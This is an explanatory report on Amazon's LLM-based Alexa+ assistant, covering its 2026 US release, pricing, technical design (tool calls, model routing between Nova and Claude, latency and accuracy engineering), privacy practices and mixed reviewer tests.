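# Amazon's Alexa+ and the competition among voice assistants in 2026

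## What did Amazon release in February 2026, and what came before it?

Alexa+ is the version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can produce language and choose actions in response to requests in ordinary words. Amazon announced it on 26 February 2025, gave people access gradually over most of a year, and opened it to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026. Members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership for delivery, video and music, get it at no extra charge. Anyone else can pay $19.99 a month or use a limited free version. Alexa+ succeeds the original Alexa, which Amazon launched in 2014 and which matched spoken requests to a fixed set of commands.

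### Voice assistants before ChatGPT

A voice assistant is software that interprets a spoken request and then answers aloud or carries out a task, such as starting a song or adding batteries to a shopping list. It usually runs on a phone or a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon sells smart speakers under the name Echo and smart displays, which add a screen, under the name Echo Show.

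An Echo stays idle until its microphones pick up a wake word, which marks the start of a request. The wake word is normally "Alexa", but an owner can change it to "Computer" or "Ziggy". After detecting it, the device sends a recording of the request to Amazon's data centers for processing, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Because most of the work happens on its servers, Amazon could later put a new assistant into speakers that people had bought years earlier.

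Apple brought Siri to the iPhone in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa with the first Echo in 2014, and Google followed with Google Assistant in 2016. All three worked in roughly the same way. The software turned speech into text, matched the text to one of the request types that engineers had prepared, such as "set a timer", and picked out the details, such as "ten minutes". This method works well for short requests that people phrase in much the same way every time and that have one right outcome, but it works badly for almost everything else. A speaker without a screen also has no menu, so owners had no easy way to find out what the speaker could do. Outside developers could add abilities, which Amazon calls skills, to Alexa, but users generally had to remember a skill's name to open it.

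So the millions of households that bought Echo speakers kept to what worked, using them mainly for timers, music, the weather and smart-home devices such as lights, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon accepted this for years because it treated Alexa largely as a loss leader that would sell devices and draw people further into its other services.

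In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. People could type a half-formed question, get several paragraphs back, and ask for a better version. Alexa, which lost track of a conversation after one sentence, looked old by comparison, and TechRepublic writes that the new systems raised questions about whether it had a long-term future. ChatGPT could not yet set a timer or turn off a lamp, while Amazon had spent close to a decade connecting Alexa to other companies' lamps, locks and music services. But Amazon lacked a program that could hold a conversation and use those connections. It demonstrated an early version of such a program in September 2023, but only began rolling it out to customers in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

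### From the announcement to the release

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, opened the event of 26 February 2025, and Panos Panay, who runs the company's devices business, led the demonstrations. In *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, Day and Gurman (2025) called Alexa+ the biggest overhaul of the assistant since its introduction. The models came from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2025) listed Ticketmaster, Grubhub, Uber and Whole Foods among the partners. Amazon also promised a new app and a website, Alexa.com, so people could use the assistant away from a speaker.

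Amazon's main promise was that Alexa+ would get errands done as well as talk. Its announcement (Amazon, 2025) gives the example of a broken oven, for which Alexa+ will go to Thumbtack, a website for hiring tradespeople, find a repairer, arrange the visit and report back when it has finished, all without supervision. This passage was still in the future tense after Amazon updated the text in July 2026, but the company's February 2026 release notice lists scheduling home repairs among the things customers can already do.

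Early Access, the invitation phase, began in March 2025. At first, customers needed an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21 smart display, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices*, published at the time. They could join a waiting list or skip it by buying a new Echo. The rollout was slow, and the Consumer Reports reviewer didn't get access until October. Amazon said only that the phase would last "through at least January 2026". Alexa+ was free during this phase, even for people without Prime.

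The trial was long partly because a language model can produce answers nobody planned for, which the original Alexa, with its fixed commands, rarely did. Amazon said it used the preview to collect feedback, improve performance and add safeguards. Some delay is easy to defend for software that orders groceries and books rides with a customer's money. But the delay meant that Alexa+ reached the general public more than three years after ChatGPT, when many people were already used to a chatbot. By then, tens of millions of customers had joined Early Access, according to Amazon.

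In January 2026, before the official release, Amazon opened Alexa.com to people in Early Access at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. Around the same time, it began switching Prime members' Echo devices to Alexa+ without asking them first. Stuff's *Amazon’s Alexa+ will run on almost all devices* reproduced the message that members received, which promised that the upgrade "takes just a few minutes and won't require any action from you" and that a confirmation email would follow. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) pointed out on 12 January that members could not refuse the switch in advance. They could only undo it afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

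Some of the Prime members who were upgraded were furious. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* collected complaints from Reddit about slow responses, the new voices, advertising, and the loss of functions such as reading Kindle books aloud. Several people objected mainly to being upgraded without their consent. One user went back to the original Alexa but described getting so many ads there that they returned to Alexa+. These complaints are self-selected, so they don't show how many households reverted. They do establish that automatic upgrades happened, a point on which coverage of the release is contradictory. On release day, 9to5Mac's *Alexa+ launches for all US users* reported that Amazon would not upgrade current users automatically, "at least not yet", but Amazon's own message to Prime members, sent weeks earlier, shows that it had already upgraded some of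 them.

The release of 4 February ended the waiting list. It also settled who would pay.

### Three ways to get it

Amazon's release notice, Amazon (2026), offers US customers the following choice. The Prime prices are the ordinary ones at the time of the release.

| Version | Price | Where it works | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ with Prime | No extra charge; Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year | Echo and other compatible Alexa devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app | None |
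| Alexa+ Standard | $19.99 a month | The same | None |
| Alexa+ chat | Free | Alexa.com and the Alexa app, by text | Amazon caps the amount |

Subscribing to Alexa+ alone makes little sense for a buyer, because it costs five dollars a month more than a Prime membership that includes it. The gap grows to about $100 a year if the member pays for Prime annually. AppleInsider called the arrangement odd, and *Amazon*, a report from the German technology publisher heise, called the separate subscription a very bad deal. Amazon probably set the price to steer people into Prime. heise also expected that free access for Prime members might be temporary, but more than eight months later, on 20 October, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) still described Alexa+ as free for all Prime members.

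The free chat offers much less than the other two options. A person types a question and reads the answer, as with an ordinary chatbot. According to heise, it had no voice output at the release. There is also no free version on Echo devices, Fire TV (Amazon's television devices) or Fire tablets, according to Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*. Panay wrote on the day of the release that "now anyone can try it on their devices", in a post reprinted in The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* (2026). On an Echo, however, only Prime members and people who pay $19.99 can use Alexa+. A household without Prime that had tested Alexa+ for free on its kitchen speaker had to start paying, either for Prime or for Alexa+ itself, or go back to the original Alexa.

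Amazon presents unlimited use as the main attraction for Prime members. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, told GeekWire on release day that the offer is for people who use AI tools but cannot or do not want to pay for a separate subscription, including students who "bounce around between different chat assistants" when they reach the limit on a free one. It was less clear whether Alexa.com could replace those chatbots. GeekWire's reporter tried using it for the article, with an interview transcript and some background documents, and found that the site accepted only one file at a time, while other chatbots accept several. After uploading the files, the reporter could ask an Echo speaker about them, and had already been doing the same with emails from a child's school.

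Rausch told GeekWire that 76% of what customers do with Alexa+ is unavailable in any other AI, a figure he used to support the claim that it is a different kind of product. The number comes from Amazon's internal data, and his examples included smart-home control, family calendars, music and restaurant bookings. A chatbot on a website in early 2026 would struggle with much of that list, but Google Assistant and Siri had been switching lights and playing music for years, so the figure looks far less impressive if the comparison includes them. It is better evidence that people who moved to Alexa+ kept using it largely for the household jobs they had always given to Alexa.

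### Devices and countries

Hardly anyone needed a new speaker to use Alexa+. Rausch had said at CES in January that 97% of the devices Amazon had ever shipped could run it, and Stuff put the number of devices at 600 million. The 97% figure includes devices people no longer use. Since the devices that cannot run Alexa+ are mostly the oldest ones, the share among those still in use may well be higher. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists the exceptions: the first two generations of the Echo and of the Echo Show, the first Echo Dot and Echo Spot, the Amazon Tap, the Fire 7 tablet, and televisions and tablets with old versions of Amazon's Fire operating system.

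A device on that list keeps the original Alexa even if other devices on the account have been upgraded to Alexa+. A family with a 2014 Echo in the bedroom and a newer one in the kitchen therefore has two assistants that respond to the same name, but only the one in the kitchen can follow a conversation.

The original Alexa also remains available to people who prefer it. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gives a second exit command, "End Alexa+", in addition to the one in the January message, and says any household member can turn Alexa+ off without affecting the account holder's subscription. The device then returns to the original Alexa with one setting changed: Follow-Up Mode is switched on. This mode keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after an answer so that the user doesn't have to repeat the wake word. Users who don't want it have to turn it off separately.

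Alexa+ reached other countries later, mostly through Early Access. Canada, where testing had begun in autumn 2025, opened to everyone by June 2026, according to Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). By late July, Amazon had Early Access running in Brazil, Mexico, the UK, Germany, Austria, France, Italy and Spain. India followed in September, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026). ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reported that Japan followed on 29 October and that Amazon plans to repeat its American pricing scheme there, charging 3,000 yen a month but nothing extra for Prime members.

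On the day of the US release, Apple's improved Siri was more than a year and a half late, according to AppleInsider. Google was still planning to replace Google Assistant with Gemini across Android devices, GeekWire noted. OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time gave free users a handful of messages before moving them to a weaker model.

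## How does Alexa+ turn a spoken request into an action?

The original Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands, called intents, and filled in the command's blanks, called slots, with details such as "kitchen lights". Ordinary program code then ran the command the same way every time. If a request fitted none of the intents, Alexa responded with an apology or ran the wrong command.

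Alexa+ uses a large language model to match a spoken request to an action. The model receives the words of the request and a description of the software it can use, then writes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program such as a lamp's controls or a booking service. Engineers still have to prepare the actions, but they no longer have to predict how people will phrase their requests, so "It looks dark in here" can lead to the same instruction as "turn on the lights".

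Two Amazon employees who worked on the change, Sai Rupanagudi from the product team and the engineer Luu Tran, explained it in late 2025 at re:Invent, the yearly conference of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The talk is Amazon's account of its own product, though Tran spent much of it on things that had gone wrong. Rupanagudi said customers had learned "Alexa speak", phrasing requests so the machine could process them, much as people once did with search engines. The engineers wanted to make that unnecessary without breaking any of the routines and device connections that households already used.

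### One request from start to finish

Alexa's original design is poorly suited to a request like "Alexa, turn off the kitchen lights in ten minutes and book a table for four at seven", because the request contains two commands and leaves out part of the second. Alexa+ processes it roughly as follows.

1. The Echo detects the wake word by itself. Amazon's servers start work before the next word arrives, looking up the account, the device and its time zone.
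2. The Echo sends the audio to Amazon's data centers. The newest Echo devices have AZ3 and AZ3 Pro chips that do some speech and audio processing on the device, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, but the language models run in the cloud.
3. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Later steps don't have to wait for the end of the sentence. If a request begins "let me know when", the software can start looking among the reminder functions straight away.
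4. A router picks a language model. Amazon's engineering post of February 2025 names two families, Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, and describes the choice as a balance between accuracy and speed.
5. The model picks an "expert". Amazon uses this word for a group of systems, capabilities, programming interfaces and instructions that handles one type of task. The lights need an expert for smart-home devices, and the table needs one for restaurants.
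6. The model picks one of the functions that the expert offers and fills in the details.
7. Conventional software carries out the instruction and returns a result, such as "done" or "no table free".
8. The model turns the result into a sentence, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

After the sixth step, the two tool calls might look like this. The function names are invented for illustration.

```
switch_light(device = "kitchen lights", state = off, delay = 10 min)
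find_table(people = 4, time = 19:00, date = today?, restaurant = ?)
```

The first call is complete. The second lacks a restaurant and a day because the speaker named neither, and "seven" only probably means the evening. Alexa+ has to ask for these details or use what it has stored about the household. At the Japanese launch on 28 October 2026, an Amazon presenter avoided the problem by giving nearly all the details, which people rarely do in everyday requests: a favorite restaurant, four people, 20 November, 7 p.m. Alexa+ replied that it would check availability, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026).

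### Nova, Claude or something newer

Since the day Alexa+ was announced, Amazon and outside observers have disagreed about which models do the important work. In February 2025, CNBC's sources credited Claude with the assistant's more advanced abilities. Amazon answered, in the version of the story that NBC Miami carried, that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex ones. Both accounts can be true if most conversations are about timers and lamps, because Nova could then handle 70% of them and still leave most of the difficult ones to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* says only that its models help power the assistant. A day after the US release, Fortune (2026) still described Alexa+ as using a mix of the two model families.

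Amazon has been trying to rely less on Claude. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarized internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026, obtained by Business Insider, that describe Amazon moving Alexa+ requests to its own models to cut costs. The move was evidently incomplete on 29 June, when The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) listed Alexa among the products that depend heavily on Claude. The article also reported that Amazon was considering OpenAI and other suppliers because Anthropic will charge it by the token (a word or piece of a word) from 2027.

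A month later, Amazon began retiring much of the Nova family. In *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, Constantin (2026) lists Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas among the models being retired and says Amazon would concentrate on a single new model, due at re:Invent. Amazon presented that model, Ergo, there at the start of December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) describes Ergo as an open-weight model, which other companies can adapt for their own products, built for software engineering and long-running tasks. It would be far more than a simple request, such as switching off a lamp, requires.

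For late 2026, the evidence therefore still best supports the view that Alexa+ uses a mix of Amazon's own models and Claude, in unknown proportions and with no confirmed role for Ergo. Amazon can also change the mix without customers noticing. Tran explained that the team first built in the ability to swap models because the early ones were weak, then kept it in the finished product. Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts the models, lets engineers replace one while Alexa+ is running.

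### Why long chains of steps fail

Each step in the path can go wrong, and a later step can seldom rescue an earlier one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a request needs four steps: recognizing the speech, picking the expert, picking the function and filling in the details. Suppose also that each step succeeds 97% of the time. The chance that all four succeed is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885,

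or about 88.5%. A household that makes twenty requests a day would then see two or three failures daily, even though every component looks good when engineers test it alone. The example sentence is worse off. Its two halves share the speech recognition but need three further steps each, and seven steps at 97% come to about 81%. To get a four-step request back up to 97%, engineers would have to raise each step to about 99.2%.

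These figures assume that the failures are independent and that none are corrected along the way. A clarifying question, such as "Which restaurant?", corrects some. But if the model sends a dinner booking to the calendar expert, the restaurant won't be booked even if every later step works. For this reason, Tran called choosing the expert probably the most important and difficult step.

To improve accuracy, Tran's team put sample requests, each with its correct tool call, into the prompt, the text that the model receives with every request. Engineers added another sample whenever testers found a bug. Accuracy eventually fell, because some samples contradicted others and the number of samples distracted the model from the current request. Similarly, including a list of the household's lamps in the prompt helps with "turn on the lights" but makes mistakes more likely with "play some music".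 Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, since fixing one problem caused another elsewhere.

The engineers deleted many of the samples and redesigned the functions so that each one's purpose was clear from its description. Even telling the model to use the "create reminder" function to create a reminder, which seems harmless, made it less accurate.

It isn't clear that Alexa+ can reliably handle two requests in one sentence yet. Amazon's 2025 post says that it can string several calls together, such as booking a lunch and then texting the plan to a friend. But *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Business Insider, describes an unreleased project, Moonraker, meant to do almost the same thing. The article says Moonraker would handle a request like "order me a ride and text my friend", whereas Alexa+ stops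 after one task. According to the documents, the project's graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, would cost more than $100 million in 2026, and one proposal would delay the project or scale it back. Amazon probably wouldn't consider spending that much if Alexa+ already handled such requests well, so a user who asks for the lights and the table in one sentence may have to repeat the request for the table.

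### Conversation can vary, light switches can't

A language model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually selects one with some randomness, so the same request can produce different wording each time. This variation is welcome in a bedtime story, but it causes problems in an instruction to a lamp, whose controls accept only an exact command and an exact device name. If the device is named "kitchen lights" and the model writes "kitchen lamp", a command to turn it off may fail.

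The model can also name a device that doesn't exist. Tran described a household with five speakers where the model makes up 67 and sends the music to one of the imaginary ones. The family hears nothing, but the software registers a success.

Amazon deals with this by limiting what the model decides. Tran pointed out that "Alexa, stop" doesn't need a language model. Simpler programs can also answer some questions about a document, such as a school timetable emailed to Alexa+, without feeding the whole document to the language model. For requests about devices, the model gets a list of those in the home and writes a tool call, then conventional code operates the device. Separate safety checks, called guardrails, examine the model's inputs and outputs because, as Tran put it, "We just didn't trust the models." The documents that TechNews summarized also show Amazon adding more "deterministic"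 responses, which are the same every time and reduce computing costs.

To answer factual questions, Alexa+ first retrieves current text and gives it to the model to answer from, a technique known as grounding. It does this because a model's training data goes out of date and the model may invent facts it doesn't have. Amazon signed up the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other news outlets as sources.

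As engineers tuned Alexa+ for speed and accuracy, it became robotic, and they had to make its responses less rigid. They wanted it to respond to "Alexa, I'm bored" by offering music one day and returning to last week's holiday plans on another, but "turn on the lights" had to turn on the lights every time. Customers can now also choose among four speaking styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet, and Sassy, which don't change what the assistant can do.

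### Where the seconds go

People expect a lamp to respond to a spoken request at once, even though they will wait for a chatbot to type. Rupanagudi put the limit on a spoken assistant's response time at a second or two. MacRumors' *Amazon to Launch New AI-Powered Alexa Using Anthropic's Claude* (2024) cited a Reuters report that early versions of the new Alexa running on Amazon's own models sometimes took six to seven seconds to reply. Complaints from Prime members whom Amazon upgraded in January 2026 still included slow answers.

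Most of the delay comes from the language model, which spends most of its time generating output. Tran said that with the models Amazon was using, producing a token of output took several orders of magnitude longer than reading a token of input. Models are often more accurate when they first write out their reasoning, a technique called chain of thought, but the customer would have to wait for that extra output. Amazon's engineers therefore used the technique to find bugs but left it out of the finished product.

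The most effective remedy was to run the model less often. If booking a table requires separate functions to search, check the time and make the reservation, the model may have to run three times. Engineers merged such small functions into larger ones so that a single run could cover several steps. This should also improve accuracy, because fewer runs leave fewer chances for error.

The system also saves processing by reusing work on the parts of the prompt that never change. Every request includes the same description of Alexa's identity, its experts and its rules, so the system can store the model's processing of that text. It can reuse the stored work only up to the first token that differs, so engineers put the stable text first and the changing text last. They also replaced long device identifiers with short stand-ins, partly to save tokens and partly so that one family's identifiers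 wouldn't prevent reuse for other families' requests. The order of the prompt also affects accuracy, because models give extra weight to whatever comes last, so reordering it for speed can change what the assistant does.

Amazon also uses a small, fast model to make an initial prediction, which the system starts acting on while a larger model processes the same request. If the two models agree, the customer saves time. If they don't, the system discards the first result. This method is safe only for actions that do no harm or that software can undo. In the example, Alexa+ could start looking up available tables based on the initial prediction, but it should not reserve one.

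### Websites and device makers

This depends on a service offering a programming interface, or API, through which other software can give it instructions. Many companies have no API, or have one that covers only some of what customers want to do. For these cases, Amazon says it taught Alexa+ to use a company's website as a person would.

Software of this kind generally works in a loop. A model examines the page, chooses a button to press or a box to fill in, examines the resulting page, and continues until the task is complete. In the broken oven example, each page Alexa+ has to get through on Thumbtack adds more chances for error. A website's owner can also move a button without warning, whereas companies usually try to keep an API stable. Speed matters less here because Alexa+ works in the background. A direct connection is still better where one exists, and Amazon has been trying to get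 more companies to build one.

In July 2026, Amazon released new tools for developers. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) lists a smart-home toolkit, support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Amazon Wallet, which handles payment by voice. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as an open standard for describing a service's functions to a language model. A company that has already written such a description for a chatbot can reuse much of it for Alexa+.

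The toolkit lets makers of lamps, locks and appliances connect deeper features of their products to the assistant, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*. A robot vacuum's maker, for instance, might offer more than "start" and "stop". Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, expected the changes to make smart homes much easier to control, but owners benefit only if their device's manufacturer connects those features. More functions also give the model more to choose from, and Tran's experience with overloaded prompts suggests that Amazon will have to limit which ones it shows the model for each request.

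### What leaves the house

Echo devices send a recording of each request to Amazon, and owners can no longer prevent this. Until 28 March 2025, US customers with a fourth-generation Echo Dot, an Echo Show 10 or an Echo Show 15 could have the device convert their speech to text and send only the transcript. Amazon removed this option shortly before Alexa+ reached its first customers, saying that its generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, in which case it deletes them after processing, but they then lose Voice ID, which recognizes household members by their voices.

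Alexa+ also draws on information beyond the latest request. Amazon says this includes what customers have bought, listened to and watched, where they have parcels sent and how they like to pay. People can add facts, such as a daughter's vegetarian diet, and can share emails, photos and documents for Alexa+ to summarize or act on. Alexa+ also infers preferences from repeated behavior and sometimes asks the customer to confirm them. A conversation that begins on an Echo can continue on a phone or in a car, so the record of it is tied to the account rather than to one device.

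Alexa+ can also use cameras and sensors to carry out requests. Rupanagudi gave the example of a standing request for an alert if nobody has fed Daisy, the family's golden retriever, by noon. Alexa+ has to check a Ring camera near the food bowl every day to do this. AWS describes a system called Omnisense that combines camera and sensor data to learn a home's patterns, so that Alexa+ can start a morning routine when it recognizes a particular person or warn that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. Customers can review their interactions and change settings in the Alexa Privacy dashboard.

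With this much information, Alexa+ could fill the gaps in the restaurant request without asking anything. Whether it should depends on its permissions, which Amazon has described only vaguely. The original Alexa required a spoken PIN before it unlocked a door and let owners protect purchases with a code. Neither Amazon's engineering post nor its updated announcement lists the actions that Alexa+ must confirm with the customer first, and in the oven example Amazon promises that the customer won't need to intervene at all. It would be reasonable to use the engineers' rule for guesses to decide when Alexa+ must ask. Alexa+ could then turn off the kitchen lights without checking, because anyone can turn them on again, but it would read back the restaurant, the day and the hour before it booked the table.

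## Does Alexa+ work better than the Alexa it replaced?

Most testers agree that Alexa+ is better than the original Alexa at conversation and at understanding smart-home requests phrased in ordinary words. They agree much less about how well it handles timers, alarms, music and lamps, the main reasons people bought an Echo. Several found it slower or less reliable at these tasks, and some went back to the original.

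Reviewers have generally compared Alexa+ with their memory of the original, without running the same requests on both. Two of the reviewers below say the original had been getting worse before Amazon replaced it, so "better than the old Alexa" is a lower standard than it would have been in 2018.

### Early Access, from summer 2025 to January 2026

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, tried an early version of Alexa+ on an Echo Show 8 in summer 2025 and described it in a column that Malaysia's The Star ran as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Alexa+ set three kitchen timers from one sentence, emailed him an itinerary for a day in San Diego, and made up long stories for his three-year-old. But when he told it to cancel an alarm, which he had done hundreds of times with the original Alexa, nothing happened. It also gave the wrong answer when he asked which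 box grater the review site Wirecutter recommends, though he noticed before ordering it. Roose called Alexa+ too unreliable to recommend and decided to go back to the original. Amazon's Daniel Rausch told him there were "some edges to sand" and that many of the flaws would soon be fixed.

Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, was kinder after a few weeks with an eight-inch Echo Show, though he called his article a first impression rather than a formal review. He found Alexa+ vastly better at conversation than the original, but no better than ChatGPT's voice mode. It ordered an Uber without trouble and found him cheap soccer tickets, but the tickets took four minutes of talking, and he wondered whether his phone would have been just as quick. It couldn't book the sushi restaurant he wanted because the restaurant didn't use OpenTable, the only reservation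 service then connected to Alexa+. When he asked it to speak more slowly, it sped up, and he needed several minutes to get it back to normal.

Although the two men judged Alexa+ differently, both liked talking to it and some of the new tasks it could do, and both had trouble with something simple.

Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ reviewer pans new AI* collected other early reactions. Kathryn Rath of Wirecutter, also using an Echo Show 8, had longer conversations than before and found that Alexa+ could refer back to earlier conversations. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar played games with it and had it analyze his smart home for a week, and came away hopeful. When Cody Kline of The Street asked about the weather, Alexa+ played a Pitbull song. One Reddit user used to tell Alexa to turn on a fan for two hours, but Alexa+ didn't understand the request, so they had to build a routine (a stored set of automatic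 actions) instead.

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy tested Alexa+ in her own smart home for The Verge in September. Tangermann's *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess* emphasized the drawbacks she found, but the passages that Siegler quotes are more balanced. Tuohy was often frustrated, and blamed weak hardware and limited integration with her devices. But Alexa+ also suggested routines, built them, changed them when she asked and tested them, all within minutes and without the Alexa app.

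The best case for Alexa+ comes from Daniel Wroclawski's Consumer Reports article, *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa because the original Alexa had become buggier. He and his family started using Alexa+ in October 2025, mainly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15. He could say "turn on the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. When he asked for the backyard lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, it created a routine for 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. With the original, he would have had to fill in a series of conditions and checkboxes in the app.

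The original Alexa often failed to understand Wroclawski's five-year-old son because he paused, repeated words and said "um". Alexa+ understood him almost every time and answered his questions at length, with pictures.

Wroclawski could also control the lights, thermostat and blinds with a single request. According to internal documents, the unreleased Moonraker project is meant to fix Alexa+ stopping after one task. Wroclawski's experience and Roose's three timers suggest that Alexa+ can handle several devices in one request, and that the limit mainly affects requests involving different services, such as a ride and a text message.

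He also found that Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a snowstorm and took weeks to recognize a motorized curtain that Siri had always been able to control. Even so, he stopped moving his smart home to other companies' systems and now talks to his Echo speakers much more. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for 3 months* was similarly positive but called the promise of fully autonomous errands half-baked.

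By January 2026, Amazon was automatically upgrading Prime members to Alexa+. In TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology*, Josephine Watson considered whether people were expecting too much from a free service that was still in testing. She quoted satisfied users, including one who could ask, while making pancakes, how much flour to use and which ingredients were left. Others said that new software always has bugs and that reporting them helps Amazon fix them. Users can also return to the original Alexa with one spoken command.

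This defense is fair for a trial that people chose to join. It is weaker for a Prime member whose speaker Amazon upgraded without asking, because the original Alexa also had no extra charge and could already turn on the fan for two hours. It weakened further on 4 February, when the trial ended and people without Prime had to start paying.

### Tests since the release

In June 2026, Bernhard Rotter tested the Early Access version of Alexa+ for Notebookcheck. In his article, *Alexa+, the Liar?*, he called the upgrade a massive leap. Alexa+ nearly always had an answer and asked for clarification when a request was unclear. It gave him the vegetarian moussaka recipe he asked for, but read the bullet points aloud as minus signs, saying "minus 500 grams of potatoes".

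A less obvious error worried him more. Alexa+ confidently told him that Lake Neufeld in Austria is only a few meters deep. It is 24 meters deep, and he noticed the mistake only because he knew people go diving there. The original Alexa would often have apologized for not knowing, which is annoying but harmless. When he repeated the question in the Alexa app to get a screenshot, he got the right answer every time. Errors that come and go like this are hard for customers to report and for Amazon to find.

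A week later, Hood (2026) recommended the service in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, partly for its more natural conversation and better integration with Fire TV.

Of the testers covered here, only pogueman counted successes and failures, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. In summer 2026, the reviewer gave Alexa+ 135 tasks on an 11-inch Echo Show lent by Amazon, and it got about half right. It was good at general questions, such as which train would reach New York by 11:30 a.m., and flawless at checking and moving calendar appointments. The reviewer called ordering an Uber by voice "amazing".

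Many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try, and some of those failed. Four attempts to create a podcast episode, made on different days, were all unsuccessful. One suggestion on the list was to text a friend about a concert, but Alexa+ could not yet send texts. Alexa+ also had trouble finding a tradesperson, the errand in Amazon's broken oven example. It didn't support septic-system repairs and offered a plumber instead. It then asked about timing and showed "ASAP" as one of four possible answers, but replied "I'm Alexa, not Shaq" when the reviewer said that answer aloud.

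The 135 requests were not chosen at random, so the usual margin of error, about eight percentage points either way, doesn't apply. A typical household asks for far more timers than podcasts, so its success rate could well be much higher than half. Some failures also had a common cause, such as one wrong setting that affected several music requests. The reviewer didn't try the tasks on the original Alexa, which could never have done many of them, so the result can't show which assistant is better. But it is strong evidence that, months after the release, Amazon was advertising features that did not work reliably.

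The newest test, mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), published on 5 November, is also one of the most negative. Martin Thalberg has several Echo devices and had relied on the original Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio. He tried Alexa+ for a week and switched it off in exasperation. He complained that by making Alexa smarter, Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work.

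Amazon did fix some early problems, but others were still there a year later, as the following comparison shows.

| Early problem | Later experience |
|---|---|
| Roose emailed Alexa+ a research paper, but it couldn't find the document (summer 2025) | Uploads also failed at first for Consumer Reports, then began working; Alexa+ later needed prompting to find a recipe it had already recited |
| Alexa+ got both addresses wrong for an Uber ride, as Consumer Reports found (late 2025) | pogueman ordered a ride without trouble (summer 2026) |
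| Del Rey had to repeat the wake word after ordinary pauses (July 2025) | Follow-Up Mode, now on by default, keeps the microphone open but can pick up other people's conversations, as Notebookcheck found (June 2026) |
| Alexa+ told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't (July 2025) | pogueman had much the same problem (summer 2026) |

The developer tools of July 2026 address Tuohy's complaint about shallow control of her devices, but only for some brands, as Mehrotra noted.

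### Failed commands, slow answers and an unwelcome personality

Failures of basic commands are the most serious of the three, because the original Alexa usually handled those commands well. Music is the clearest example. When pogueman asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played two wrong pieces and then nothing, while saying that the song should be playing. Hours later, the reviewer worked out that Alexa+ had the household's Spotify account listed as free, and free accounts don't allow requests for individual songs. A message saying so would have solved the problem in a minute. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* had already reported in January that some users couldn't get Alexa+ to play Christmas songs.

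Rotter's kitchen timer failed in a new way. He set it while his parents were talking nearby and later found that Alexa+ had deleted it. He suspects that Follow-Up Mode picked up part of their conversation and Alexa+ treated it as a command to cancel the timer. Owners can turn this mode off, but they may never learn that it caused the problem.

Amazon has mostly responded to such failures one at a time. A spokesperson suggested that Del Rey change a setting in the Alexa app, but he gave up looking for it after about ten minutes. Amazon's engineers went through pogueman's history with the reviewer's permission. The company then said it had begun fixing several of the bugs, but that the account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having".

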